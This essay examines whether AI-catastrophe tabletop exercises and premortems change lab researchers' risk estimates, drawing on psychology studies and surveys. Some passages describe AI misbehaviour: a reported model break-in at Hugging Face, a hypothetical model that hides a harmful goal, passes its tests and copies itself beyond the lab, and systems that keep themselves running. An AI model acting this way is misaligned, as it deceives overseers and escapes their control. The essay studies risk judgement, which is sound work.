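The US Army held its Pentagon exercise on 27 April 2026 for a different purpose, to speed up its use of AI agents to defend its networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The 14 senior cybersecurity executives who took part came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to find existing AI tools that would give the defenders an advantage.

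In that story, the danger is the enemy's AI, and the remedy is to quickly adopt more AI on one's own side. The Army hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Such a scenario could easily leave an executive both more worried about AI and keener to build it faster, so an evaluator would need to ask about both.

An earlier Army exercise, in September 2025, had even less to do with research staff. It gathered about 15 chief executives, whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion, and led to a project to bring AI to the Army's planning, budgeting and supply chains, and to troops in the field.

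The closest thing to a measured result in the U.S. Army account is the list of 19 points to think about or improve that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, took away. None of them was a specific product. This is one general's list of lessons for the Army, and it doesn't show how the exercise affected the executives from OpenAI or Google.

### From executives to researchers

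Executives and researchers need to learn different things from these exercises. An executive in a tabletop exercise practises making a decision she has the authority to make at work. A researcher who finds a dangerous test result usually has to persuade someone else, and may need to keep trying after her manager has said no. Some of these exercises may have worked very well for the people who attended, but an exercise could improve an executive's decisions without making it any easier for a researcher to persuade someone.

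The participants also aren't representative of lab staff. Governments and companies invite people who are already responsible for security or strategy, and they probably take the scenarios more seriously than a randomly chosen engineer would. Even if all 14 executives at the Pentagon had come away more cautious, that would be little reason to expect the same from a team that trains models.

Exercises for leaders could affect researchers indirectly. If a chief executive has rehearsed halting a training run, and her staff know it, an engineer may find it less daunting to ask her to halt one. But the company would have to tell its staff what happened in the rehearsal, including any moment when its leaders chose a launch over safety, and it might be reluctant to do so.

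Google's Moral Imagination workshops may be the nearest thing inside the companies to an exercise meant to change how engineers think, but they deal with the ethics of a team's own work rather than with catastrophe. OpenAI's most visible recent attempt to change its researchers' behaviour relies on rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that teams should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. The documentation is eventually meant to reach the standard of a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

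According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from a different team then writes a "dissent report" looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the safety case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also counts safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run.

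Writing a dissent report resembles a tabletop exercise or a premortem in that it makes finding problems the engineer's job, but here a real training run depends on the result. An engineer who has written one has practised disagreeing with colleagues about safety under more realistic conditions than most exercises could offer. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice, so it is too early to know whether the reports will be thorough or perfunctory.

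These rules would also complicate any test of an exercise at OpenAI. If researchers there began raising more concerns next year, the cause could be the exercise, the dissent reports, the performance reviews or the memory of a model breaking into Hugging Face. The company would need to compare participants with similar colleagues who worked under the same rules but had not taken part.

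## Why would acting out a catastrophe change how likely or serious it seems?

An engineer can leave an exercise more worried about AI without having learned any new facts about it. Psychologists have studied several possible reasons for this, mostly with students and with events far more ordinary than an AI catastrophe. Their participants usually imagined something or wrote a list, rather than spending an afternoon playing a chief executive. The results are therefore only a rough guide to what a role-play game would do.

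### Picturing the event

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports that students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some of the students to explain the result they had imagined made no difference. So a participant in an exercise might find a catastrophe more likely just from picturing it, even if nobody gives a convincing account of how it would happen.

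The effect can also be limited to some forecasts. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their forecasts of the team's record were no different. An evaluator at a lab could look for the same pattern by asking engineers both how likely a catastrophe is and how many serious safety incidents they expect next year. If only the first estimate goes up, the exercise may have made the disaster vivid without changing how they think the technology will behave.

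Imagining something can affect behaviour too. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. But subscribing is easy and pleasant, so the effect may not extend to harder, less pleasant actions such as telling a manager that a launch should wait.

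A 1985 study tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Imagining a disease made it seem more likely when people could picture it easily and less likely when they couldn't. People seem to treat difficulty imagining something as a sign that it won't happen. Most people can picture a week of headaches, for example, but hardly anyone can picture an inflamed liver, and that has nothing to do with which illness is more common.

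AI catastrophes also vary in how easy they are to picture. RAND's robot scenario, with hijacked vehicles and 26 dead in Los Angeles, is much easier to picture than an AI system that slowly gains power by giving officials good advice. An engineer who tries and fails to picture the second may conclude that it is far-fetched. Organisers who want a strong reaction will be tempted to choose the robot scenario, and participants could go home worrying about the more vivid danger when the other is at least as likely.

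### Assuming that the plan has failed

A premortem, which starts by assuming that a plan has failed, lets people raise worries they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article. He wrote that a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%.

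Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists 13 ways to fail instead of 10 may have found three more real weaknesses, or it may have padded the list.

Klein later tested the premortem with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. In their experiment, presented in 2010, 178 people evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to the abstract in ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts*, from a crisis management conference, some critiqued the plan, some listed its pros and cons, some listed only cons, some did a premortem, and a baseline group used none of these techniques. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most, by about twice as much as either kind of list, according to Collins.

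The participants then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Evaluators of an AI exercise should therefore choose carefully when to hand out the questionnaire. Engineers may look much more worried just after the simulated disaster than an hour later, once they have discussed what could have prevented it.

Imagining failure may also affect people more than imagining success. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who did a premortem, which meant imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence than a group doing an unrelated task, while those who imagined success did not differ from that group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or with others made no detectable difference. Both experiments were small, but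 they give some reason to doubt that an optimistic scenario would cancel out a frightening one.

All of these experiments measured confidence in a plan, but people can lose confidence in a sound plan. In a 2016 experiment that Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring whether a premortem makes people right more often. They randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems its planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these problems. Expert judges who didn't know which method each team had used also rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible.

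A lab could copy this design by giving its engineers the plan for a past project that went wrong in a way they haven't heard about. It could then compare how often teams that act out a failure and teams that just talk find the real cause. This would be a much better test than asking the engineers whether they feel more aware of the risks.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people tended to blame their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results.

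An engineer at an AI lab who has just acted out an AI catastrophe can blame China, a careless rival or her own chief executive, and the games have players in all of these roles. She might leave convinced that the danger is real but that her team's tests have nothing to do with it. A facilitator could counter this by asking each player what someone in their actual job should have done differently.

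Even when people find fault with their own plans, they may not change them much. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that did premortems early in a year-long video game project. On average, each team thought of about 18 reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. Excessive complexity was a common worry, yet few teams simplified their games.

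### Considering several futures

Scenario planners have long hoped that thinking through several futures would make managers less sure of their forecasts, but early experiments gave conflicting results. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in their forecasts of things like the world's population decades ahead. It is hard to say why the results differed, because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

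The best evidence on experts comes from American freight transport. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops for public agencies deciding what to build over the next 30 years. The experts first said whether they would recommend each investment, such as a port or a rail line, and how confident they were. They then spent a morning on one scenario, which included a fictional newscast, and answered the same questions again. In the afternoon they exchanged views with groups who had worked on other scenarios, and answered a third time.

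At the first workshop, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 189 of 343 judgements, but overall confidence hardly changed. They felt highly certain about 158 judgements beforehand and 157 afterwards, because they became highly certain about nearly as many judgements as they stopped being highly certain about. At the second workshop, they changed 198 of 285 judgements, and average confidence rose from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is complete certainty.

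The changes did follow a pattern, though, with experts becoming keener on investments they had found useful in the morning's scenario and less keen on those they had found wasteful. The researchers had assigned people to scenarios largely at random, so the scenarios probably caused a good part of this. But every expert attended a workshop, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway when busy people filled in the same long questionnaire twice.

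Most AI exercises take participants through a single future per session. If lab staff respond as the freight experts did, engineers who play through the theft of a model will end up favouring better security, while those who play through a race with China may favour speed. Neither group would necessarily be less sure of its conclusions than before.

Seeing several scenarios together had a different effect in a workshop at the US Department of Transportation, where participants chose between more and less flexible ways of funding infrastructure (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016, *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*). After seeing all the scenarios, more participants wanted to give money to a region without committing it to particular projects, and fewer wanted to pay for specific projects immediately.

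This might be the most useful result in the scenario research for a lab. An engineer who has played through three quite different futures might prefer a limited release, which the company can withdraw, to publishing a model's weights, which it can't undo. She could prefer this without thinking a catastrophe any more likely than before. But one workshop may not be enough to make the preference last. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) argue in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that organisations get the full benefit only if they link scenarios to their other processes.

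### Fear, and something to do about it

The evidence so far has mostly been about likelihood. How serious a danger seems depends more on emotion, which mental pictures appear to strengthen. Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare* describes an Australian study in which people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, had weaker physical reactions than others to frightening stories but equally strong reactions to frightening pictures. A tabletop exercise is mostly talk, so it probably frightens people with a strong visual imagination more than their colleagues. Video, like the newscasts in the freight workshops, might reduce this difference.

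Fear doesn't reliably lead to action. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model in which people facing a threat judge how bad it is for them and whether they can do anything effective about it. People who think the threat is serious try to reduce the danger if they believe they can. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

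An engineer at an AI lab who calls a scenario science fiction after a frightening session may have found a flaw in it, or she may be protecting herself from a thought she can't act on. The facilitator would need to ask for her reasons before judging whether she is sceptical or in denial.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which pooled many experiments on frightening messages, supports part of Witte's model. The messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better if they also told people how to deal with the danger. Witte's model implies that frightening messages without such advice would backfire, but the meta-analysis found that they generally didn't, though they may still cause stress.

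How people picture the remedy matters as well. Kim, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2024) found that, among people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, those with darker fantasies about the disease and less dark ones about the vaccine's side effects were less hesitant and did more towards getting vaccinated. The researchers didn't find the same combined effect for expectations, meaning what people thought would actually happen. They measured the fantasies rather than creating them, so people who already leaned towards the vaccine may have imagined it more favourably.

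If something similar is true of lab staff, an exercise needs to do more than make the catastrophe vivid. For an engineer, the remedy might be asking to delay a launch, and its side effects might be an angry manager and a missed promotion. She can probably picture those better than a rogue AI. A game could have her ask for the delay, deal with the manager's objections and see the project carry on afterwards. But if managers at her company do punish people for asking, the game would give her false comfort.

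### Is the new estimate more accurate?

Changing someone's estimate is easier than improving it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* mentions that in the early 1970s Shell worried that its young geologists were too confident in predicting oil or gas. The dry wells cost the company millions of dollars, but the geologists could see from them where they had gone wrong. Nobody can check estimates of an AI catastrophe this way before it is too late, so the best anyone can do is ask whether a participant had good reasons for changing her mind.

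Take a story in six steps, each of which has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A lab automates most of its AI research | 70% |
| One of the resulting models develops a harmful goal | 49% |
| The lab's tests miss it | 34% |
| The lab gives the model wide access to its computers | 24% |
| The model copies itself to machines outside | 17% |
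| Nobody manages to shut the copies down | 12% |

If a story has six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole story has only about a 12% chance of coming true (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). In a game, the players go through the steps over several hours. Each step seems reasonable given what came before, and nobody multiplies the probabilities. The details that make the story convincing also make it less likely, since each is one more thing that has to happen.

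People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed story as more likely than a simpler one it contains. In *Temporal explanations*, Kelly and Khemlani (2023) found a new version of this fallacy, in which people given conflicting timelines preferred an explanation that reconciled them to the simpler conclusion that one was wrong. Players in a debrief may do something similar if they invent a reason for an implausible turn in the game instead of concluding that the facilitator made a mistake.

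Multiplying the steps can also make disaster look too unlikely, because the 12% covers only this one story and there may be other routes. A second route, independent of the first and just as likely, would bring the total to about 22%. A sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and forgetting that some of them have alternatives. For instance, if the model can do its damage from inside the lab, it doesn't need to copy itself anywhere.

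A disaster that the organisers scripted in advance provides no evidence about how likely disasters are. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, and then takes part in an exercise whose author had already decided that the AI would escape. She would have seen the same ending whether the true chance was 50% or one in a million, so she should still think it is 5%.

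In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003) gave people descriptions of events and told them how each had turned out. Being told of an outcome made it seem more likely, even when the report was false, and changed which details seemed relevant. After a simulated AI escape, an odd test result from the first round will look like an obvious warning, though in a real lab it would be one of hundreds of odd results, most of them harmless.

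An exercise can still give her a good reason to change her estimate if it leads her to a possible failure she hadn't considered. Suppose she had put the chance that a future model has a dangerous hidden goal at 20%, the chance that her lab's tests would miss it at 10%, and the chance that nobody would then stop the model at 50%. Multiplied together, these give a 1% risk (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5). During the game, the player in the role of the AI avoids obvious misbehaviour and passes every test, as happened in one session of the AI 2027 exercise. Afterwards, she checks her lab's tests and finds that they only look for obvious misbehaviour. She now thinks they would miss a hidden goal half the time, which raises her estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%.

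The increase is justified because it rests on a fact about the tests that she could show to a colleague who had never played the game. The exercise only led her to check them. She might equally have found that the lab already tests for subtle misbehaviour, in which case she should have lowered her estimate. If an engineer knows beforehand that a session will leave her more worried, she should either be suspicious of the added worry or already be that worried before the session starts.

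Supporters of the exercises reasonably reply that staff may start from an estimate that is far too low because the outcome was never concrete to them. There is some evidence that professionals make this kind of mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a 1988 study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a list of possible causes of a problem, with six of the 12 removed. Managers who had all the causes in mind would have assigned the missing six's share of the probability to "all other", but they gave that category very little. A researcher who spends her days making a model faster may likewise leave out of her estimate any disaster she has never had reason to picture. If so, even an unfairly vivid exercise could bring her estimate closer to the truth.

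I think this reply works for some staff and not for others. Curi's industry insiders, for example, hardly needed help picturing a major incident. People can also make the managers' mistake in reverse. If an exercise walks them through six ways an AI could escape and no ways engineers could catch it, they may forget about the safeguards as easily as the managers forgot about the missing causes. A fairer exercise would spend as much time on why each step might not happen.

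It would also help to ask participants what they don't know. Research described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence* found that people become less overconfident when prompted to consider what information they are missing. An engineer whose estimate has gone from 2% to 10% could write down what she would need to know to be surer of the new figure. She might write "whether our monitoring covers training runs", which she could then check. If she can't think of anything, the drama of the exercise may have raised her estimate more than anything she learned.

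## Do exercises change what AI researchers believe about the risk?

Nobody seems to have published a study measuring what AI researchers believe about catastrophe before and after an exercise. The closest evidence comes from a public talk, a climate role-play, an experiment with short readings and some long debates between forecasters. People new to a subject often changed their minds, while people who already knew the arguments mostly didn't. The effect on a lab would therefore depend a lot on what its staff already believe, and surveys differ widely on that.

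### Where AI researchers start

In the summer of 2024, 4,260 people who had written papers on AI completed a University College London (UCL) survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common answers. 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

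The 3% is easy to misread, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and still name misinformation, which she can already see happening. Researchers sound more worried when asked for a probability. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which adapted the question for a study at Harvard.

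Researchers disagree about which kind of question is fairer. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think the AI Impacts wording pushes respondents towards extinction as an answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. An evaluator at a lab should probably ask both kinds of question, because an exercise could raise an engineer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% without changing what worries her most.

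Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements, unless many people skipped one of the questions. They presumably think the danger deserves some attention but less than it gets, and an exercise could change one of those opinions without changing the other.

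Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, almost regardless of their main goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Experts who knew the ideas better tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable), 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

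Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. If so, exercises could reduce it by introducing people to the ideas. But the correlations are weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation may also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety, where people both know the terms and worry about the risks.

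The newest survey points to much more concern. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Comparing this result with UCL's 3% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds, because the two surveys asked about different things, and a researcher can favour a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks. Their views may well have changed, though, since UCL's fieldwork predates reasoning models, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

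### What lab staff believe

Few of the people in these surveys are known to work at the leading labs. In the UCL survey, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Field's sample included only 18 people from industry, a category much broader than the leading labs. They were slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and 36% of them wanted artificial general intelligence as fast as possible, compared with 23% of all respondents. The group is too small for these differences to show much about the views of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

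The largest piece of evidence about lab staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), one of their central concerns is that AI systems could start designing their own successors before anyone can reliably give them the right goals.

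A petition can't show the average view, though, because nobody knows what the people who didn't sign think. Some may consider the danger imaginary, and others may want something much stronger. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures. An engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign without contradicting herself, since she would only be asking for the option to slow down.

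Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An exercise could still change a narrower belief, such as whether he thinks his company's tests would catch a particular failure.

### The people who run the games

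The three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising think running it changed their views. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), an expert in drawing out people's judgements questioned them about the 43 games they had run. They had become much more concerned about an AI race, and particularly that fear of AI could lead to a war between states. They had also become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

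These changes are more useful than a higher estimate of doom would have been, because they concern things people could negotiate about. The facilitators didn't reach a settled view of how it would all turn out. They wrote that they swung between optimism and pessimism, and that the uncertainty had become more visceral.

This is weak evidence, though. It comes from three people who helped build a game about AI risk, looking back over four years in which ChatGPT also came out. They admit they were unprepared for their gut reactions to seeing so much progress in a product, and some of their new worries may come from that rather than from the game. An engineer would also normally play once, not 43 times. Adler's account of what his own session did for him has similar problems.

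Gruetzemacher and colleagues also announced an evaluation, by Mani and others, of the game's effect on participants. Two years later, it does not appear to have been published. It would be useful even without a control group. The facilitators noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about AI safety, so splitting the evaluation's results by year might show whether the game had less effect on better-informed players.

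### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that AI models trained on human writing may be better placed than other kinds of AI to understand human values.

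In anonymous polls before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
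|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Random changes of mind can't explain the upward shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 increases would be about 1 in 17,000. But something other than the arguments could have influenced them. They saw the same question again just after hearing Soares explain how AI could kill everyone, so they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The anonymous poll reduces this demand effect but doesn't eliminate it, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk.

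The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the questions twice but did something else in between. The most informative control group would probably have heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is small. If newcomers in that group had lowered their estimates by 12 points, it would suggest that newcomers tend to follow whoever spoke to them last, which would count against the idea that exercises improve people's judgement.

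Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares treat the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. They may be right, but the added confidence could also be unwarranted, because an hour is a short time in which to become surer about a question on which researchers' answers differ so widely.

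The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 40 completed only the first poll. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second poll, the average increase among all attendees was smaller than six points.

Ten experts are too few to show that an exercise would do nothing for lab staff. Even if the experts had been as likely to go up as the group who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have realised how little they knew, while people who disagreed with Soares might have felt more expert. This could explain part of the pattern in the table.

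### A role-play about the climate

World Climate resembles an AI exercise much more closely than a talk does. Participants play delegates to United Nations climate negotiations and propose cuts in their countries' emissions. A facilitator enters the proposals into a computer model that calculates how much the world would warm. The first proposed cuts are usually far too small, so the delegates have to negotiate again.

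In 2018 Rooney-Varga and colleagues reported on surveys of more than 2,000 participants, taken before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. After the sessions, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and wanted to learn and do more. Americans who opposed government regulation of the market gained as much as the others, even though people with that view are more often sceptical about climate change. Participants whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become keener to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to wanting to act.

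This is the best evidence that a role-play can shift how people see a global danger, including people who might have resisted a lecture. As in the Harvard study, there was no control group, and participants could tell what the organisers cared about. Their wish to do more is also only a stated intention.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the climate exercise's computer model. Players learn from the model that modest emissions cuts don't prevent dangerous warming, which is true of the real climate and which scientists can check. An AI exercise relies instead on the designers' rules and the facilitator's judgement. Seeing his pledge fail in the model therefore gives a climate sceptic a good reason to think again, and a much better one than an AI researcher gets from losing to a colleague pretending to be a superintelligence.

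### Trying to persuade informed people

Only one of these studies, Field's survey, randomly assigned AI experts to groups, and it tested the effect of reading rather than of taking part in an exercise. Each expert read one of four short texts. These included a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, which served as the baseline. The experts rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's account had much the same effect as the other texts.

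Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading for five minutes is also very different from playing for four hours. But the experts' comments suggest how a scenario can fail to persuade this audience. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to forecasting the future by extending a graph. They found the text by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, slightly more convincing than the others. A lab might therefore do better with a facilitator whose technical work its engineers respect.

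Giving informed people more time to argue doesn't seem to bring their views much closer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, but this did little to narrow the gap between the groups. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

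The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly, and gave them eight weeks to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. They found some questions whose answers ought to matter to both, such as whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

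The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of AI having severe effects on humanity, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about timing, which may be why the fast progress assumed in games like Intelligence Rising puts some people off.

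An exercise might still persuade sceptics where argument failed. These forecasters mainly exchanged written arguments, and results from World Climate suggest that a sense of urgency matters more than knowledge. Playing a president for an afternoon might therefore move a sceptic who was unconvinced by a hundred pages of text, though nobody seems to have tested this on sceptical AI researchers. But the sceptics in the 2023 project had spent weeks thinking about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and they had reasons for finding it unlikely. If an exercise changed their minds without answering those reasons, it would be hard to call the change an improvement.

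A more modest approach is to find out in advance what *should* change people's minds. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did a version of this with the same institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters gave forecasts that assumed certain AI test results, such as matching top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. An engineer could do something similar before an exercise by writing down which findings would double her estimate of the risk. If her estimate doubles during the exercise without any of those findings coming up, she has reason to doubt the change.

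### Why informed staff may move less

Someone who has already heard the arguments learns less from hearing them again. If an engineer already accounted for deceptive models in her 10% risk estimate, encountering one in a game is no reason to raise it. She may also learn more from the opposing arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts at Harvard may have been better able to see the strength of the counterarguments.

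Pride and money can also stop researchers from changing their estimates. A researcher who owns shares in her lab and has told her friends for years that the danger is exaggerated may not change her mind, however good the exercise is. An evaluator who sees only that she said 2% before and 2% after can't tell whether she is being stubborn or has thought it through. Asking for her reasons would help, although clever people can usually justify a view they hold out of pride or self-interest.

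However, the Harvard poll measured only familiarity with the arguments about AI risk, not skill at AI, so an engineer who had trained models for ten years could have counted as a newcomer. Field's results suggest that many AI researchers are in this position. There are probably fewer at the leading labs, where colleagues have been signing petitions about the risks, but a team that makes models run faster may well include some. If the Harvard pattern holds, an exercise would change these researchers' estimates the most and the safety team's the least, but if a lab relied on volunteers, the safety team would probably be the one to sign up.

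People close to a technology may also be less certain about it than those at a distance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research that predicts this. If it's true of AI, some lab staff might be easier to persuade than their expertise suggests, at least about how the systems they work with could fail.

### The exercise or the news?

In 2026, it would have been hard to separate an exercise's effect on lab staff's beliefs from the effect of events. Soon after the Hugging Face breach in August, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By mid-September, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

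People who had thought about AI risk for years were also changing their views. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her no matter how often she revised her predictions. These examples suggest that real evidence can change informed people's views considerably.

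The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) polled people working in national security about AI shortly before the incidents became known. The poll's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

Suppose a lab surveyed some engineers in July, ran an exercise in early September, and surveyed them again two weeks later. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 18%, but the average among similar engineers who missed the exercise also rose, from 10% to 16%. The exercise could account for two points at most, and perhaps none if the more worried engineers had been keener to attend. Without the comparison group, the lab could also miss a real effect. If it had announced much better monitoring that month, everyone's estimate might have fallen, and an exercise that kept people alert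 to the remaining danger would have looked useless.

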